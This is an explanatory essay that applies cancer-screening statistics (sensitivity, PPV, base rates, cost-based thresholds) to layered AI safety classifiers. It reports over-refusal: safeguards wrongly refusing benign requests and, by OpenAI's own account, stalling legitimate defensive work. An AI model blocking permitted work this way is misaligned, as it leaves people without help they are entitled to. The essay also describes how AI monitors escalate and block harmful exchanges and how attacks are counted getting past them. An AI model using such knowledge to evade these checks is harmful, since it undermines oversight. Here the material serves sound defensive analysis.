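# What cancer screening teaches about thresholds for layered AI safety classifiers

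## Screening programmes, safety classifiers and the terms used to judge them

Cancer screening tests people who have no symptoms, so that doctors can find a cancer, or the changes that lead to one, early enough for treatment to work better. A safety classifier is an automated system that scores how likely it is that a user's request to an AI model, the model's answer, or the two together are harmful. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run safety classifiers on their users' traffic. One of their main aims is to keep the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

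Most women who have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) do not have breast cancer, and most people who ask a chatbot about viruses or network security are not planning an attack. Cancer screening and AI safety classifiers are both imperfect, so they will miss some real cases and flag some people who are healthy or harmless. Someone therefore has to decide how suspicious a result must look before anyone acts on it.

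Public health has worked for decades on where to set a test's cut-off. According to *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), a handbook for policy-makers from the World Health Organization's European office, modern screening began in 1968, when Wilson and Jungner published ten principles for deciding whether a screening programme is worth having. One principle was that there should be an agreed policy on which test values count as positive. AI companies now set cut-offs of the same kind, but they have been doing so for a much shorter time.

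### From invitation to treatment

A screening programme is a sequence of steps, and the test is only one of them. Breast screening in England is a convenient example because official guidance, *Breast screening pathway requirements*, covers every step.

The programme first identifies everyone eligible, which in England means women from 50 up to their 71st birthday, and invites them every three years. A woman who finds a lump and goes to her doctor is outside this process because she already has a symptom. WHO calls this early diagnosis and treats it as a separate strategy from screening.

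At the appointment, a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, and two readers examine the images. Most women get a letter within two weeks with a normal result. The screening unit calls a small proportion back to an assessment clinic, which is known as recall. Staff at the clinic take more images, examine the woman and, if something still looks wrong, do a needle biopsy, which removes a little tissue for laboratory tests. A team of specialists discusses every woman who has had a biopsy and agrees on the outcome. Women with cancer go on to hospital treatment, and the others return to routine screening.

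Some programmes add a second test between the initial screen and further examination. In cervical screening, a woman who tests positive for human papillomavirus, the virus behind most cervical cancers, often has a "triage" test before she is referred for a close examination of the cervix. The triage test is meant to weed out false alarms and so limit needless examinations and treatment (Izadi-Najafabadi, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Cervical Cancer Screening Cascade*).

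Women whose mammograms look normal are not given a biopsy, so the programme cannot know at the time which of them have a cancer that the readers missed. It finds out later, if at all, through interval cancers, which PHE Screening's *Breast screening programme publishes new interval cancer guidance* (2017) defines as cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment is due. When one is found, the screening unit reviews the woman's earlier images.

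### From score to refusal

A safety classifier usually scores an exchange, which is a user's request together with the model's answer. A layered system starts with a classifier that needs little computation and scores every exchange. It is often a probe, a very small model whose input is the numbers the language model already computes internally, so running it adds almost no computation. The system then compares the score with a threshold, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write as τ in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind. If the score is above τ, the system acts on the exchange, and otherwise the model carries on as normal.

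Exchanges above the first threshold usually go to a slower classifier that uses more compute, typically another language model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a design at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They stress that the first stage escalates exchanges and does not refuse them, so it can tolerate many more false alarms than a classifier that can block. OpenAI uses a similar design for GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast first classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to sort answers by the type of threat they pose, and the system blocks high-risk answers.

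The company can refuse the request, divert it to a less capable model (a fallback), or let the answer through and log the score. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions that steer Claude's answer away from harm. Accounts that keep triggering the classifiers may also face a deeper review, some of it by people, and in serious cases a ban.

The English programme allows three weeks between a mammogram and the offer of an assessment appointment, but a classifier that blocks has to work while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the request first and then the answer in small batches as it appears. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI holds back the rest of an answer while a second check runs, and releases it if the check finds no harm.

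The steps line up roughly as follows.

| Cancer screening | Layered safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Person who attends | Exchange |
| Cancer | Harmful output |
| Mammogram | Score from the first, cheap classifier |
| Recall for assessment | Escalation to the next stage |
| Biopsy | Review by an expert or a larger model |
| Treatment | Refusal of the request, or a ban on the account |
| Return to routine screening | The answer goes out, and the next exchange gets its own score |
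| Interval cancer | A harmful output that the classifier missed and someone found later |

Two of the rows are imperfect comparisons. A biopsy examines tissue under a microscope, whereas a larger model's review is the judgement of another fallible classifier. Some designs also skip the review for the clearest cases. Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds, in which low scores pass, very high scores count as harmful without review, and only the uncertain scores in between go to the larger model. The medical equivalent would be to treat a woman on the basis of her mammogram alone, but English units wait for a confirmed diagnosis before referring women for treatment.

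The row that pairs cancer with harmful output is also imprecise, because "harmful" has no clear boundary. The boundary between diseased and healthy can be unclear too. Egemen and Schiffman, in *Artificial intelligence–based image analysis in clinical testing*, found that many images of the cervix fell between the two, and they gave those images a class of their own. A question about how a respiratory virus spreads can be similarly hard to classify. Any figure for a classifier's accuracy therefore depends on where the people who labelled the examples chose to divide harmful from harmless.

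### Two kinds of error in one table

Suppose experts have read 100 exchanges and agree that 20 are harmful and 80 harmless. A classifier gives each exchange a score from 0 to 100, and the company flags everything above 50. The results fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call this recall, but in a breast clinic "recall" means calling someone back for more tests. Specificity is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier leaves alone, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%, and always equals one minus the specificity.

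Each of these rates comes from a single column of the table and shows how often the classifier was right or wrong about exchanges that were actually harmful, or actually harmless. A person who sees only a flag needs to know how many flagged exchanges are harmful. The top row shows that 16 of the 24 are, or two-thirds. This proportion is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are. In real traffic, far fewer than one in five exchanges are harmful. Whiting, Sterne and colleagues (2008), in *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, cite research in which doctors often confused sensitivity and specificity with predictive values.

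### Moving the threshold

Nothing is special about a cut-off of 50. The company could pick another one without changing the classifier at all, and every choice produces its own two-by-two table. With the same 100 exchanges and the same scores, four possible thresholds might give these results:

| Flag scores above | Harmful flagged (of 20) | Harmless flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Total flagged |
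|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 12 |
| 60 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 6.25% | 20 |
| 50 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 24 |
| 30 | 18 | 24 | 90% | 30% | 42 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 catches two more harmful exchanges but also flags sixteen more harmless ones. Raising it to 80 instead flags six fewer harmless exchanges but misses six more harmful ones. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap, the company can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. Mammography shows the same pattern. In a study that ecancer covered in *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers*, programmes that called back fewer women had more cancers appear between screenings.

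Each row of the table gives an operating point, which is the sensitivity and false-positive rate that one threshold produces. Plotting these points for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged, and ends in the top right, where everything is. A useless test gives a diagonal line, because lowering its threshold flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate. The better the test, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the test would catch every true case and raise no false alarms.

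Whiting and colleagues illustrate this with CA 19-9, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer. At a cut-off of 39.3, the marker has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 90%, close to the figures for the made-up classifier at its threshold of 50. They also mention the area under the curve, the usual summary of a whole curve, which runs from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The area is useful for comparing tests, but not for choosing a threshold.

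Only a better test can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the company trains a new classifier that flags 18 of the 20 harmful exchanges and 4 of the 80 harmless ones, misses fall from four to two and false alarms from eight to four. The old classifier could also catch 18 harmful exchanges at a threshold of 30, but it would raise 24 false alarms.

Judging a classifier by one number is risky. A company that announces a drop in false alarms may have built a better classifier, or it may have raised the threshold and accepted more misses. Holding one error rate fixed and comparing the other shows which happened. Cunningham and colleagues do something close to this when they compare several of their classifiers. They set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then check how many known attacks get past it.

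### Blocking and measurement

Companies use classifier scores for blocking and for measurement. For blocking, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation and can lead the company to steer an answer, stop it or take action against an account. It also describes separate monitoring across many conversations, partly to understand "the prevalence of particular harms". This kind of measurement produces an estimate, such as the share of last month's exchanges in which the model gave harmful help.

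When a classifier is used to block harmful answers, a miss lets one reach a user, and a false alarm interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concedes that the company's extra checks can sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. When a classifier is used for measurement, a wrong verdict on a single exchange harms nobody, provided that the total is right or that analysts know how far off it is and can correct it.

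The table of thresholds shows how much these two standards can differ. The true number of harmful exchanges is 20. Counting flags would give 12, 20, 24 or 42, depending on the threshold. The count is right at a threshold of 60, but only because five misses and five false alarms cancel out. Blocking at that threshold would still get ten exchanges wrong. A company that fears a catastrophic answer might much prefer a threshold of 30, even though the count there is more than double the true number.

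The threshold of 60 gives the right count only by chance, and it would stop doing so if the number of harmful exchanges changed. If the next hundred exchanges included 10 harmful ones instead of 20, it would flag about 13 exchanges in total, which is too high by roughly a third.

Blocking and measurement also differ in how often the threshold should change. A team in charge of blocking will want to lower its threshold as soon as it learns of a new attack. If the threshold went from 50 to 30, the number of flags in the example would rise from 24 to 42 with no change in what users were doing, and a chart of flags per month would falsely suggest a rise in misuse. Measurement needs a fixed threshold, or at least a record of each change and of the error rates before and after it.

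Measured error rates also depend on which conversations are tested. Developers often test their safeguards on deliberately hard cases, because those best show where a system fails. OpenAI built one such test set around conversations that its earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. The rates are useful for comparing one model with the next, but it would be badly misleading to read them as a rate of harm among ordinary users.

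A company can use the same classifier to block at one threshold and count at another, because the classifier produces a score before any threshold is applied. Doctors also choose cut-offs to suit the purpose. *White Paper by the European Society for Swallowing Disorders* notes that clinicians may want high specificity where the follow-up is expensive or invasive, and high sensitivity where a missed case could be fatal. The company does have to store the scores, because it cannot later work out from the blocking verdicts alone what a different threshold would have flagged.

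## Base rates and positive predictive value

The made-up classifier in the previous section had a positive predictive value (PPV) of two-thirds, but a fifth of the exchanges it scored were harmful. Suppose the company runs the same classifier, at the same threshold, on 100,000 exchanges of which only 100 are harmful. The sensitivity is still 80%, so the classifier flags 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges. The false-positive rate is still 10%, so it also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The company now has 10,070 flags, and fewer than 1 in 100 are correct.

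The classifier hasn't changed, but the base rate has fallen from 1 in 5 to 1 in 1,000. The tenth of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags now far outnumber all the harmful ones. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the same number of false alarms would keep its PPV at only 1%.

### The formula and its odds form

The same calculation works for any test:

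PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that the test flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly. In the example, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.0008. False alarms add 0.1 × 0.999, or 0.0999, to the denominator, so the PPV is 0.0008 / 0.1007, or about 0.8%.

A version that uses odds is easier to work out in one's head. Odds compare the number of harmful cases with the number of harmless ones, so a base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

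odds after a flag = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

This works because 80% of harmful cases are flagged but only 10% of harmless ones are, so flagging multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by eight. Doctors call this multiplier the positive likelihood ratio. With starting odds of 1 to 4, as in the first example, a ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 4, which is a PPV of two-thirds. With starting odds of 1 to 999, it gives 8 to 999, which is a PPV of about 0.8%.

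The odds form also shows what likelihood ratio a test needs. For half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio must be 999, so a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%.

### What a recall means in breast screening

Mammography has a likelihood ratio close to that of the made-up classifier. *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs* (Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues, 2025) puts its sensitivity at 87% and its false-positive rate at 11%, a ratio of about 8. Breast cancer is also rare among women having routine screening. English units screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

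American clinics call back 10–12% of women after each screening round, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. It also says that about 0.5% of the women called back have cancer, but this is probably a slip for 0.5% of the women screened. The figure as written would mean that American screening finds cancer in about one in 1,800 women, a small fraction of the English rate. If screening finds cancer in 0.5% of all women screened, the PPV of an American recall is 4–5%.

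European programmes generally aim to call back about 3–7% of the women they screen. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared women whose radiologists used AI software to read their mammograms with women whose radiologists did not.

| Programme | Called back per 1,000 screened | Cancers found per 1,000 screened | PPV of a recall |
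|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100–120 | about 5 | 4–5% |
| Germany, without AI | 38.3 | 5.7 | 14.9% |
| Germany, with AI | 37.4 | 6.7 | 17.9% |
| England, if recall is in the European range | 30–70 | 9.0 | 13–30% |

Some of the gap between England and the United States comes from the base rate. English women have a mammogram every three years, and many American women have one every year or two, so more cancers can build up between English appointments. The threshold matters too. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* covers 12 units that read images for the same screening organisation. In 2013 their recall rates for women at a first screening ranged from 4.1% to 11.5%, and the PPV of a recall from 7.4% to 21.6%.

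### False alarms add up

A woman risks a false alarm at every screening appointment. Over ten years of annual screening, 56% of American women have at least one if their clinic uses ordinary digital mammography, and 50% if it uses tomosynthesis, a newer method that builds up a layered image of the breast. With a mammogram every two years, the figures are 38.1% and 35.7%. All four figures come from the same review as the American recall rate. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 11% of women have an unnecessary needle biopsy over ten years of annual screening.

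If every round carried an independent 11% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over ten years would be 69% (1 − 0.89^10). The real figure is lower, most likely because some women's mammograms are harder to read and those women get several of the false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges, about the refusal rate at which Anthropic compared its classifiers. If the errors fall at random, a person who has 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. But the errors probably do not fall at random, so a virology student is likely to get many more than one, and someone who only asks for recipes may never see any.

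False alarms add up when a person takes several tests. Madhavan and colleagues modelled 100,000 Americans who each take a separate blood test for every one of ten cancers that applies to their sex, with every test as accurate as mammography. In a year, the tests would find 412 cancers that existing screening misses, but would also lead to 93,289 investigations of people without cancer, for a PPV of 0.44%. A single test for all ten cancers with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would find 298 cancers and lead to 497 investigations of people without cancer. GRAIL, which sells a multi-cancer test, paid for the study, and the tests in both scenarios are hypothetical. But the arithmetic is sound, and it applies to any AI company that adds a new classifier for each new type of harm.

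### Multi-cancer blood tests

GRAIL's Galleri test looks for chemical marks on fragments of DNA in the blood that suggest a tumour. It also predicts where the tumour is, so doctors know where to look first. Any one cancer is rare, and a positive result can lead to scans and biopsies, so the test has a very strict threshold, which means it raises few false alarms but misses most cancers.

*Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the test worked in PATHFINDER 2, a North American study with no comparison group. The study enrolled 35,878 people aged 50 or over with no suspicion of cancer, gave them the test and followed them for a year. Among the 32,007 people with complete results, 440 were diagnosed with cancer within the year.

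| | Cancer within a year | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 173 | 114 | 287 |
| Negative test | 267 | 31,453 | 31,720 |
| Total | 440 | 31,567 | 32,007 |

The sensitivity was 39.3%, the false-positive rate 0.36% and the positive predictive value 60.3%. Multiplying the pre-test odds of 1 to 72 by the likelihood ratio of 108.9 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, which is equivalent to a positive predictive value of about 60%.

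A test with the accuracy of mammography would have found about 383 of the 440 cancers, more than twice as many as Galleri. It would also have raised about 3,470 false alarms, and only 1 in 10 positive results would have been correct. At base rates this low, small changes in specificity have a large effect on PPV. If Galleri's false-positive rate had been 1.1%, it would have raised about 347 false alarms and its PPV would have dropped to 33%. An earlier blood test fits this pattern. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* describes a study of 10,006 women in which the test had a specificity of 98.9% and a PPV of 19.4%.

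The base rate affects Galleri as much as it affects any other test. *Early detection of multiple cancers*, another review, gives the PPV from two earlier studies: 38% in the first PATHFINDER study, of people without symptoms, and 75.5% in SYMPLIFY, a study of patients whose doctors had already referred them for investigation. The SYMPLIFY figures imply that about 7% of those patients had cancer, roughly five times the rate in PATHFINDER 2, and that the false-positive rate was about 1.5%. The PPV was higher than in screening even though the false-positive rate was much worse.

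NHS-Galleri, the largest trial of the test, had a comparison group. Researchers in England took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and randomly split them into two halves. They tested the blood of one half and stored the blood of the other, then did the same one and two years later. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's accuracy in each round.

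| Round | Cancers within a year, per 1,000 people | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 37.2% | 0.44% | 84.9 | 58.0% |
| 2 | 14.9 | 27.1% | 0.40% | 67.0 | 50.4% |
| 3 | 15.4 | 26.7% | 0.50% | 54.0 | 45.8% |

Most of the drop in PPV came from lower sensitivity, and the rest from a slightly higher false-positive rate. The rate of cancer barely changed, even though the first round had already found many of the cancers. With the first round's sensitivity and false-positive rate, the third round would have had a PPV of about 57%. Neal and colleagues suggest that the cancers left for later rounds may have been less advanced, or of types that are harder to detect.

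Sensitivity therefore depends on which cases are left to find and how researchers chose them. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* reports that Galleri's sensitivity was 51.5% in an earlier study of people whose cancer status the researchers already knew. It was lower in both screening studies. A safety classifier could have the same problem. If a company bans everyone who makes crude harmful requests, the remaining harmful requests will probably be harder to spot, and the sensitivity it measured at launch will be too high.

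Despite the test's good PPV, the trial missed its main aim of reducing diagnoses of late-stage cancer (stages III and IV) across 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, counted 706 people with such diagnoses in the tested half and 688 in the other, a ratio of 1.03 after adjusting for time. Stage IV diagnoses alone were 14% lower with testing, but a rise in stage III diagnoses cancelled this out. The researchers are still following the participants and have not yet reported whether the test saves lives. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in September 2026 with an editorial whose answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no,'" as quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Grail multicancer early detection test*.

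People also learn very little from a negative result. Before the first round, a participant had a 98.4% chance of not being diagnosed with cancer in the coming year, and a negative test raised that chance to 99.0%. Across all three rounds, 2,114 of the 3,051 people with cancer had tested negative.

### Working out the PPV of an AI refusal

AI companies rarely publish a PPV for their safeguards, but anyone can calculate one from a sensitivity, a false-positive rate and an assumed base rate. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, measured both rates for two OpenAI models. It sent each model requests it thought the system should refuse and benign requests it thought the system should answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the first group and allowed 95.3% of the second. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

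Suppose 100,000 requests arrive and 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 83 | 66 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 99,900) | 4,695 | 999 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 1.7% | 6.2% |

If 1 request in 10 is harmful, 66% of Astra's refusals and 88% of Sol's are correct. Sol has the higher PPV at both base rates, but it lets through twice as many harmful requests. For each additional harmful request it stops, Astra refuses about 220 more harmless ones than Sol at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but only two more at 1 in 10.

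These figures don't measure a classifier's PPV. SecureBio tested the model and its safeguards together, so a refusal might have come from either. Its test also counts "soft" refusals, which are replies that a panel of AI models judges not to really answer the request. In OpenAI's own biology tests, which leave out the classifiers, Astra also wrongly refused more harmless requests than Sol (2.2% against 1.1%), so the classifiers probably don't account for all of the change. Benign requests written for a biosecurity test are unlikely to resemble ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so an ordinary user of Astra should see far fewer wrong refusals than 1 in 21.

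A recent audit shows how misleading a test set can be when half of it is harmful. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial classifier that screens messages for platforms with young users. The test set had 2,332 messages and conversations, about half of them harmful, covering three types of fraud, recruitment of people to launder money, gambling harm and bullying. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud. On English text, the service flagged 84.9% to 94.1% of harmful cases and 0% to 4.3% of harmless ones, depending on the category.

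For social engineering, which means manipulating a victim into giving up money or access, 95.7% of the flags on the test set were correct. If 1 message in 100 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 18% of flags would be correct. For bullying and money-mule recruitment, about 35% of flags would be correct.

The service made no false alarms in the other three categories, but its PPV there could still be well below 100%. Each category had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, which is too few to rule out a true false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs several thousand harmless cases with no flags.

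Real false-positive rates may well be lower than Tuzhykov's figures, because ordinary messages are easier to classify than the harmless cases in the test. The service's sensitivity on human messages may also be lower, because language models wrote all of the cases, and the service caught only 67.9% of the harmful ones written by a model that had produced little of the test set. The company that paid for the study was working for Tuteliq, although Tuzhykov says Tuteliq had no editorial control.

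### Messages, sessions and accounts

A base rate of "one in 1,000" means little unless the unit is specified, such as messages, sessions or accounts. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, and each sends 100 messages, split evenly across ten sessions. Five of the accounts belong to people who want help with an attack, and each of those five accounts sends ten harmful messages, spread over two sessions.

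| Unit | Total | Harmful | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Session | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Account | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 200 |

Base rates are usually higher for larger units such as accounts, because one harmful message makes the whole account count as harmful. A higher base rate raises PPV if all else is equal, but flagging accounts can still lower it, because false alarms build up across each account's messages. Say the classifier catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It then flags 40 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones, for a PPV of 29%. If the company flags every account with at least one flagged message, it catches all five attackers but also flags about 95 innocent users, and the PPV drops to 5%.

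The result changes greatly if an account is flagged only after three flagged messages. The attackers would almost certainly still reach three, but only about one in 7,000 innocent users would, so nearly every flagged account would belong to an attacker. This assumes that false alarms occur at random, which is too optimistic for the same reason as in mammography. A security researcher who triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again, and could reach three flags in an afternoon.

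One account on OpenAI's API may belong to an app with thousands of users, so the account is not always the right unit. OpenAI lets these account holders attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

An account's history can also change the base rate for its next request. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk. In the odds form, those accounts start with higher odds, so harm is more likely at the same score than it would be for an ordinary user. Doctors likewise take a blood test result more seriously in a patient who already has symptoms.

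### Whether a low PPV condemns a test

Medical practice suggests that a classifier with a PPV of 1.7% may still be useful. Only about 6% of patients whom English family doctors refer urgently for suspected cancer turn out to have it, according to Neal and colleagues, and the health service still considers the referrals worthwhile. American mammogram recalls have a similar PPV, and most of the women called back need only more images. Galleri's PPV was about ten times higher, but the test did not reduce late-stage cancer in the trial.

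Whether a PPV is too low depends mainly on what happens after a flag. At 1.7%, a company gets about 58 flags for each harmful request it catches. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, this takes a little computation and perhaps adds a short delay. If a person reads every flagged exchange and spends five minutes on each, finding one harmful request takes nearly five hours. If the company bans every flagged account, it bans about 57 innocent people for every guilty one, which would be very hard to defend.

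PPV also doesn't measure the total number of flags. Suppose only 1 exchange in a million involves a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, and a classifier catches every attempt while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges. In 100 million exchanges, it would flag all 100 attempts and about 10,000 harmless exchanges, for a PPV of about 1%. A small team could read all the flags in a few months. A company that rejected this classifier because 99% of its flags were wrong would lose the chance to find all 100 attempts.

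## Choosing a threshold from the costs of each error

Decision theory can turn the judgement of whether a low PPV is acceptable into a rule for setting the threshold.

Let B be the gain from acting on a harmful exchange instead of letting it through, and let C be the cost of acting on a harmless one. If an exchange has a probability p of being harmful, acting on it gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C. The company should act when the gain is larger than the cost:

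pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the company should act only when harm is more likely than not. If the benefit of stopping a harmful answer is 500 times the burden of interrupting a harmless user, the company should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in a 1975 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits as the origin of the "treatment threshold". As *The threshold model revisited* explains, their model assigns a value to four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who has the disease, and treating or not treating one who doesn't. B is the difference in value between treating and not treating a patient with the disease, and C is the difference for a patient without it. *Piloting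 a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, because it kills quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

### Finding the best point on the ROC curve

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier produces a score. One solution is to compare the total gains and costs at each threshold. Take the made-up classifier again, with 100,000 exchanges of which 100 are harmful, and let C equal 1.

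| Flag scores above | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Net gain if B = 100 | Net gain if B = 500 | Net gain if B = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 2,498 | **2,502** | 22,502 | 247,502 |
| 60 | 75 | 6,244 | 1,256 | **31,256** | 368,756 |
| 50 | 80 | 9,990 | −1,990 | 30,010 | 390,010 |
| 30 | 90 | 29,970 | −20,970 | 15,030 | **420,030** |
| Flag everything | 100 | 99,900 | −89,900 | −49,900 | 400,100 |

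With B at 500, the best of these thresholds is 60. Lowering it to 50 would catch five more harmful exchanges but flag 3,746 more harmless ones. Only about 1 in 750 of the extra flags would be correct, and the rule requires at least 1 in 501.

A threshold of 50 is too low, even though its PPV of 0.8% is well above the required 0.2%. PPV is an average over all flags, including the easy ones with very high scores, but the rule applies to the flags that a slightly higher threshold would remove.

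The best point also has a simple position on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold a little gains B for each extra harmful exchange caught and costs C for each extra harmless one flagged. The two balance where the slope of the curve equals:

(C ÷ B) × (number of harmless cases ÷ number of harmful cases)

In the example, the required slope is 999 ÷ 500, or about 2. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 raises sensitivity by 25 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 3.75, a slope of 6.7, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering it further to 50 has a slope of 1.3, which is too shallow to justify the change. If harmful exchanges become rarer, the required slope gets steeper and the best threshold rises, even if B and C stay the same.

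The difficulty is that B and C are rarely known. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says outright that in most applications nobody can measure them. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers introduced, works around this by asking at what probability a person would want to act. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The method then calculates a net benefit, where t is that threshold probability:

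net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

For the classifier with B at 500 and a threshold of 60, the net benefit is 62.5 per 100,000 exchanges. The classifier is worth as much as one that stops 62.5 harmful exchanges per 100,000 with no false alarms. Analysts plot net benefit over a range of values of t. If one classifier has the highest net benefit at every value that reasonable people might choose, the company can pick it before deciding how bad a harmful answer is, though it still has to decide that before setting the threshold.

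### Fixed budgets and limited capacity

Two simpler rules don't require a value for B. Under the first, the company decides what share of harmless exchanges it is willing to flag and uses the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Anthropic's comparison of classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1% works this way. The second rule bases the threshold on the capacity of the next stage. If reviewers can read 200 exchanges a day and the service handles a million, the threshold has to be high enough to flag no more than 0.02% of exchanges.

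Both rules are easy to check, but each can give the wrong answer when conditions change. If harmful requests become ten times more common, the cost rule lowers the threshold, but a budget for false flags leaves it unchanged. If traffic doubles but the number of reviewers stays the same, the capacity rule raises the threshold, even though an exchange with a given score is no less dangerous than before.

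Bowel cancer screening programmes have had to deal with this conflict in public. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in a stool sample that people collect at home. The laboratory reports the result in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool (µg/g). The programme refers anyone at or above its cut-off for further tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera.

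### Why the Dutch programme raised its cut-off

The Netherlands started national screening in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 µg/g, chosen after years of pilot studies. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) reports that more people took part than expected (71% against a planned 60%) and that far more of them tested positive than expected. In July 2014 the programme raised the cut-off to 47 µg/g.

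| | Planned, cut-off 15 | Actual, cut-off 15 | Actual, cut-off 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| PPV for cancer or advanced adenoma | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 people tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 people tested | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |

Advanced adenomas are growths that are large or look abnormal under a microscope, and some would become cancer. The actual rates are adjusted for age because the people invited first were older.

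The immediate problem was a shortage of colonoscopies. A presentation by Erasmus MC (2014), the Rotterdam hospital that helped to evaluate the programme, shows that the number needed in 2014 had risen from 28,000 to 64,000. The country had no spare capacity and waiting times were growing. Analysts compared raising the cut-off, delaying screening for some age groups and leaving out the oldest people. Raising the cut-off would lead to the fewest extra deaths.

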